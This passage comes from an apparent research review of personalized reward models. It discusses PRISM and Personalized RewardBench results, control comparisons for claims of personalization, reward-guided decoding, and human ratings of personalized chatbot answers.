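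Real judges make many of the same errors, so the effect should be smaller. Still, the two models that filtered the data and later served as test judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, gained the most from SynthesizeMe on PRISM (3.4 and 2.8 points). The other eight judges gained 0.5 to 2.4 points.

### A benchmark with written criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with criteria for what that user needs from an answer. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to PRISM. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another designed to avoid them, so researchers don't have to guess why one answer is preferred.

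The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that met the criteria 72.4% of the time for the arts, 75.9% for lifestyle and 75.5% for society. When given the criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models perform poorly at personalization.

The main scores come from models that received no information about the user. A score of 76% without that information measures how much the users' criteria overlap with general quality. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the answers differed in more than personal fit. They also differed in style, and a simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time.

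Tests with user information are more relevant to personalization. Adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered the reward models' accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the criteria from those questions. Giving the reward models these predictions recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without user information.

### Controls for a claim of personalization

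A personalized model can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with the individual user. Four comparisons help rule these out.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | Where it appears in work on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| A shared model trained on the same data | Training on this kind of conversation produced the gain | Cai et al., Lee et al., Eldagla et al., Rezk et al. |
| Another user's model | The method improves predictions whichever user it has learned from | Eldagla et al. |
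| Shuffled user labels | Extra parameters or a better training procedure produced the gain | Neither the PReF paper nor Rezk et al. include it |
| Splits by whole conversation | The model saw closely related pairs during training | EpiPersona takes each user's history from other conversations |

The shared model should have the same backbone, training data and amount of tuning as the personalized one. Ryan and colleagues came close to this when they added personas to their own shared reward model.

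To test a swap between users, researchers would predict Ana's choices with Ben's weights or profile. If accuracy stays the same, the model has learned nothing specific to Ana. If it falls, they still need to compare Ana's own profile with no profile, because the wrong profile can lower accuracy even if the right one doesn't help. Ryan and colleagues used random users to check whether personas matched participants' stated wishes, but not to check how accurately the model predicted choices.

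Researchers could test the whole training procedure by randomly reassigning conversations to users, keeping the number per user the same, and retraining the model. Any remaining advantage over the shared model can't come from learning individual users' preferences. This test would be especially informative for Lee and colleagues' method, because its lead on PRISM depends on a training loss that is cautious about noisy choices. If they repeated the shuffle 19 times and the correctly labelled data gave a larger gain than every shuffled version, there would be only a 5% chance of that result if the user labels made no difference.

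Splitting by conversation matters because one set of ratings produces several pairs. If a participant ranked four replies A, B, C, D, a random split might put A over B and B over C in the training data, which together imply the test pair, A over C. When we hold out one of the six pairs, the other five determine it in half the cases, so a model that only memorized the order and guessed the rest would score 75%. This leak can favour personalized models in particular, since each PRISM participant has only about six conversations and personal weights can fit their details.

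These comparisons guard against false gains. To avoid missing real ones, researchers can use planted signals, such as those Eldagla and colleagues added to PRISM, to check that a method can detect personal tastes when they are present.

### From ranking answers to writing them

Even a real gain in ranking accuracy may not lead to better answers. Retraining a chatbot for every user would be expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the chatbot unchanged and uses a personal reward model while it writes. At each step, the method considers the chatbot's most likely next words or word pieces and chooses the one with the highest

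$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y, v)$$

Here $y$ is the text so far, $v$ is the candidate, $\pi$ is the probability the chatbot gives it and $r_u$ is the personal reward. A larger $\lambda$ gives the reward more influence. The reward model has to score unfinished answers, which is difficult because most reward models are trained on complete ones.

The researchers then checked how often this combined score ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. The table shows the percentages for unseen PRISM participants. The last two columns use only one pair from each of 139 people, because the combined score took a lot of computation.

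| Model | Reward alone, all test pairs | Reward alone, 139 pairs | Combined with a 7B chatbot, 139 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.5 | 77.9 | 64.5 |
| PReF | 62.7 | 74.3 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 62.5 | 70.7 | not tested |
| VPL | 60.3 | 68.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 60.3 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| LoRe | 56.5 | 66.0 | 57.6 |

The shared model was the most accurate both before and after combination with this chatbot, but PReF fell behind VPL after combination. Across chatbot sizes, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between accuracy before and after combination on the 139 pairs was only 0.17 to 0.29. A tau of 0.2 means that two methods keep the same order 60% of the time. Some of the reordering is probably chance, since the standard error of an accuracy on 139 pairs is about 4 points.

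LoRe did much better on Reddit summaries, where users had one of two style preferences and each of the ten training users supplied about 2,100 comparisons. It scored 82.6% alone, compared with 73.7% for the shared model, and about 81% with a chatbot, compared with about 60%. So a personal reward can keep its advantage during decoding when users differ in simple ways and there is plenty of data.

Neither accuracy measures the quality of generated text. To measure that, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a research abstract and is scored on word overlap with the author's own title (ROUGE-1). Each training comparison pairs the author's title with one from a similar paper. The results below are for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

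| Method | Ranking accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | none | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0 | 41.1 |
| Eight retrieved examples from the user in the prompt | none | 48.9 |

A 20-point gap in ranking accuracy made no difference to the generated titles. Across all the methods and chatbot sizes, ranking accuracy was slightly negatively correlated with ROUGE-1. The shared reward model, however, scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time. This test mostly shows that the method can produce text that its own reward model scores highly.

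Retrieved examples worked best with the 3B and 7B chatbots but didn't help the smallest one. Pref-LaMP is a narrow test, though, because telling which title belongs to an abstract requires little knowledge of an author's taste, and a good title may have few words in common with the original. The researchers didn't run a comparable test of new answers for PRISM participants.

In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several complete answers and the reward model picks one, so it never has to score unfinished text. Ma and colleagues tried this with 16 answers per question and six reward models, none of which received the user's profile. Another language model checked the selected answers against the user's criteria. The quality of the selected answers had a rank correlation of 0.26 with accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, and only 0.09 with accuracy on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench.

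They also used each reward model to train a small chatbot with reinforcement learning, and the correlation for their own benchmark rose to 0.37. They describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a chatbot, but this correlation is not statistically significant. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

The least accurate of the six reward models, at about 54%, led to the second-best answers in both experiments. Another was about 66% accurate, but training the chatbot with it lowered the chatbot's average score on the criteria from 0.14 to 0.08. Training omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, which probably made such failures more likely.

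### Human ratings of personalized answers

People may not find a personalized answer better even when it uses correct and relevant information about the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took facts about 47 people from their real chatbot conversations and had three annotators decide which facts mattered for a new prompt. Five language models then wrote answers using those facts. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, giving 1,101 ratings, and considered the personalized answer no better in 54.6% of cases.

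Language models that judged the same answers rated personalization higher than the annotators did. Several open models favoured answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators were nearly indifferent to such mentions. This is another reason to be cautious about win rates from simulated users, because a language model may reward signs of personalization that people don't value.

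Zhang, Liu and August also trained small reward models on the human ratings. The models' scores correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3, similar to the best language-model judges. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325, but the reward models may still have had room to improve. If the annotators share an underlying opinion and their errors are independent, a model that predicted this opinion exactly would correlate at about 0.57 with one annotator's ratings and 0.77 with the average of three. The models may have had too little training data, since at three ratings per answer the data would cover only about 370 answers.

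These were shared reward models, so the result doesn't show how well a personalized one would do. The annotators also had to guess the wishes of the people they were judging for. PRISM-X avoided this problem by having returning participants rate their own conversations. In that study, a personal code added 1.5 points out of 100 to the gain from pooled training.
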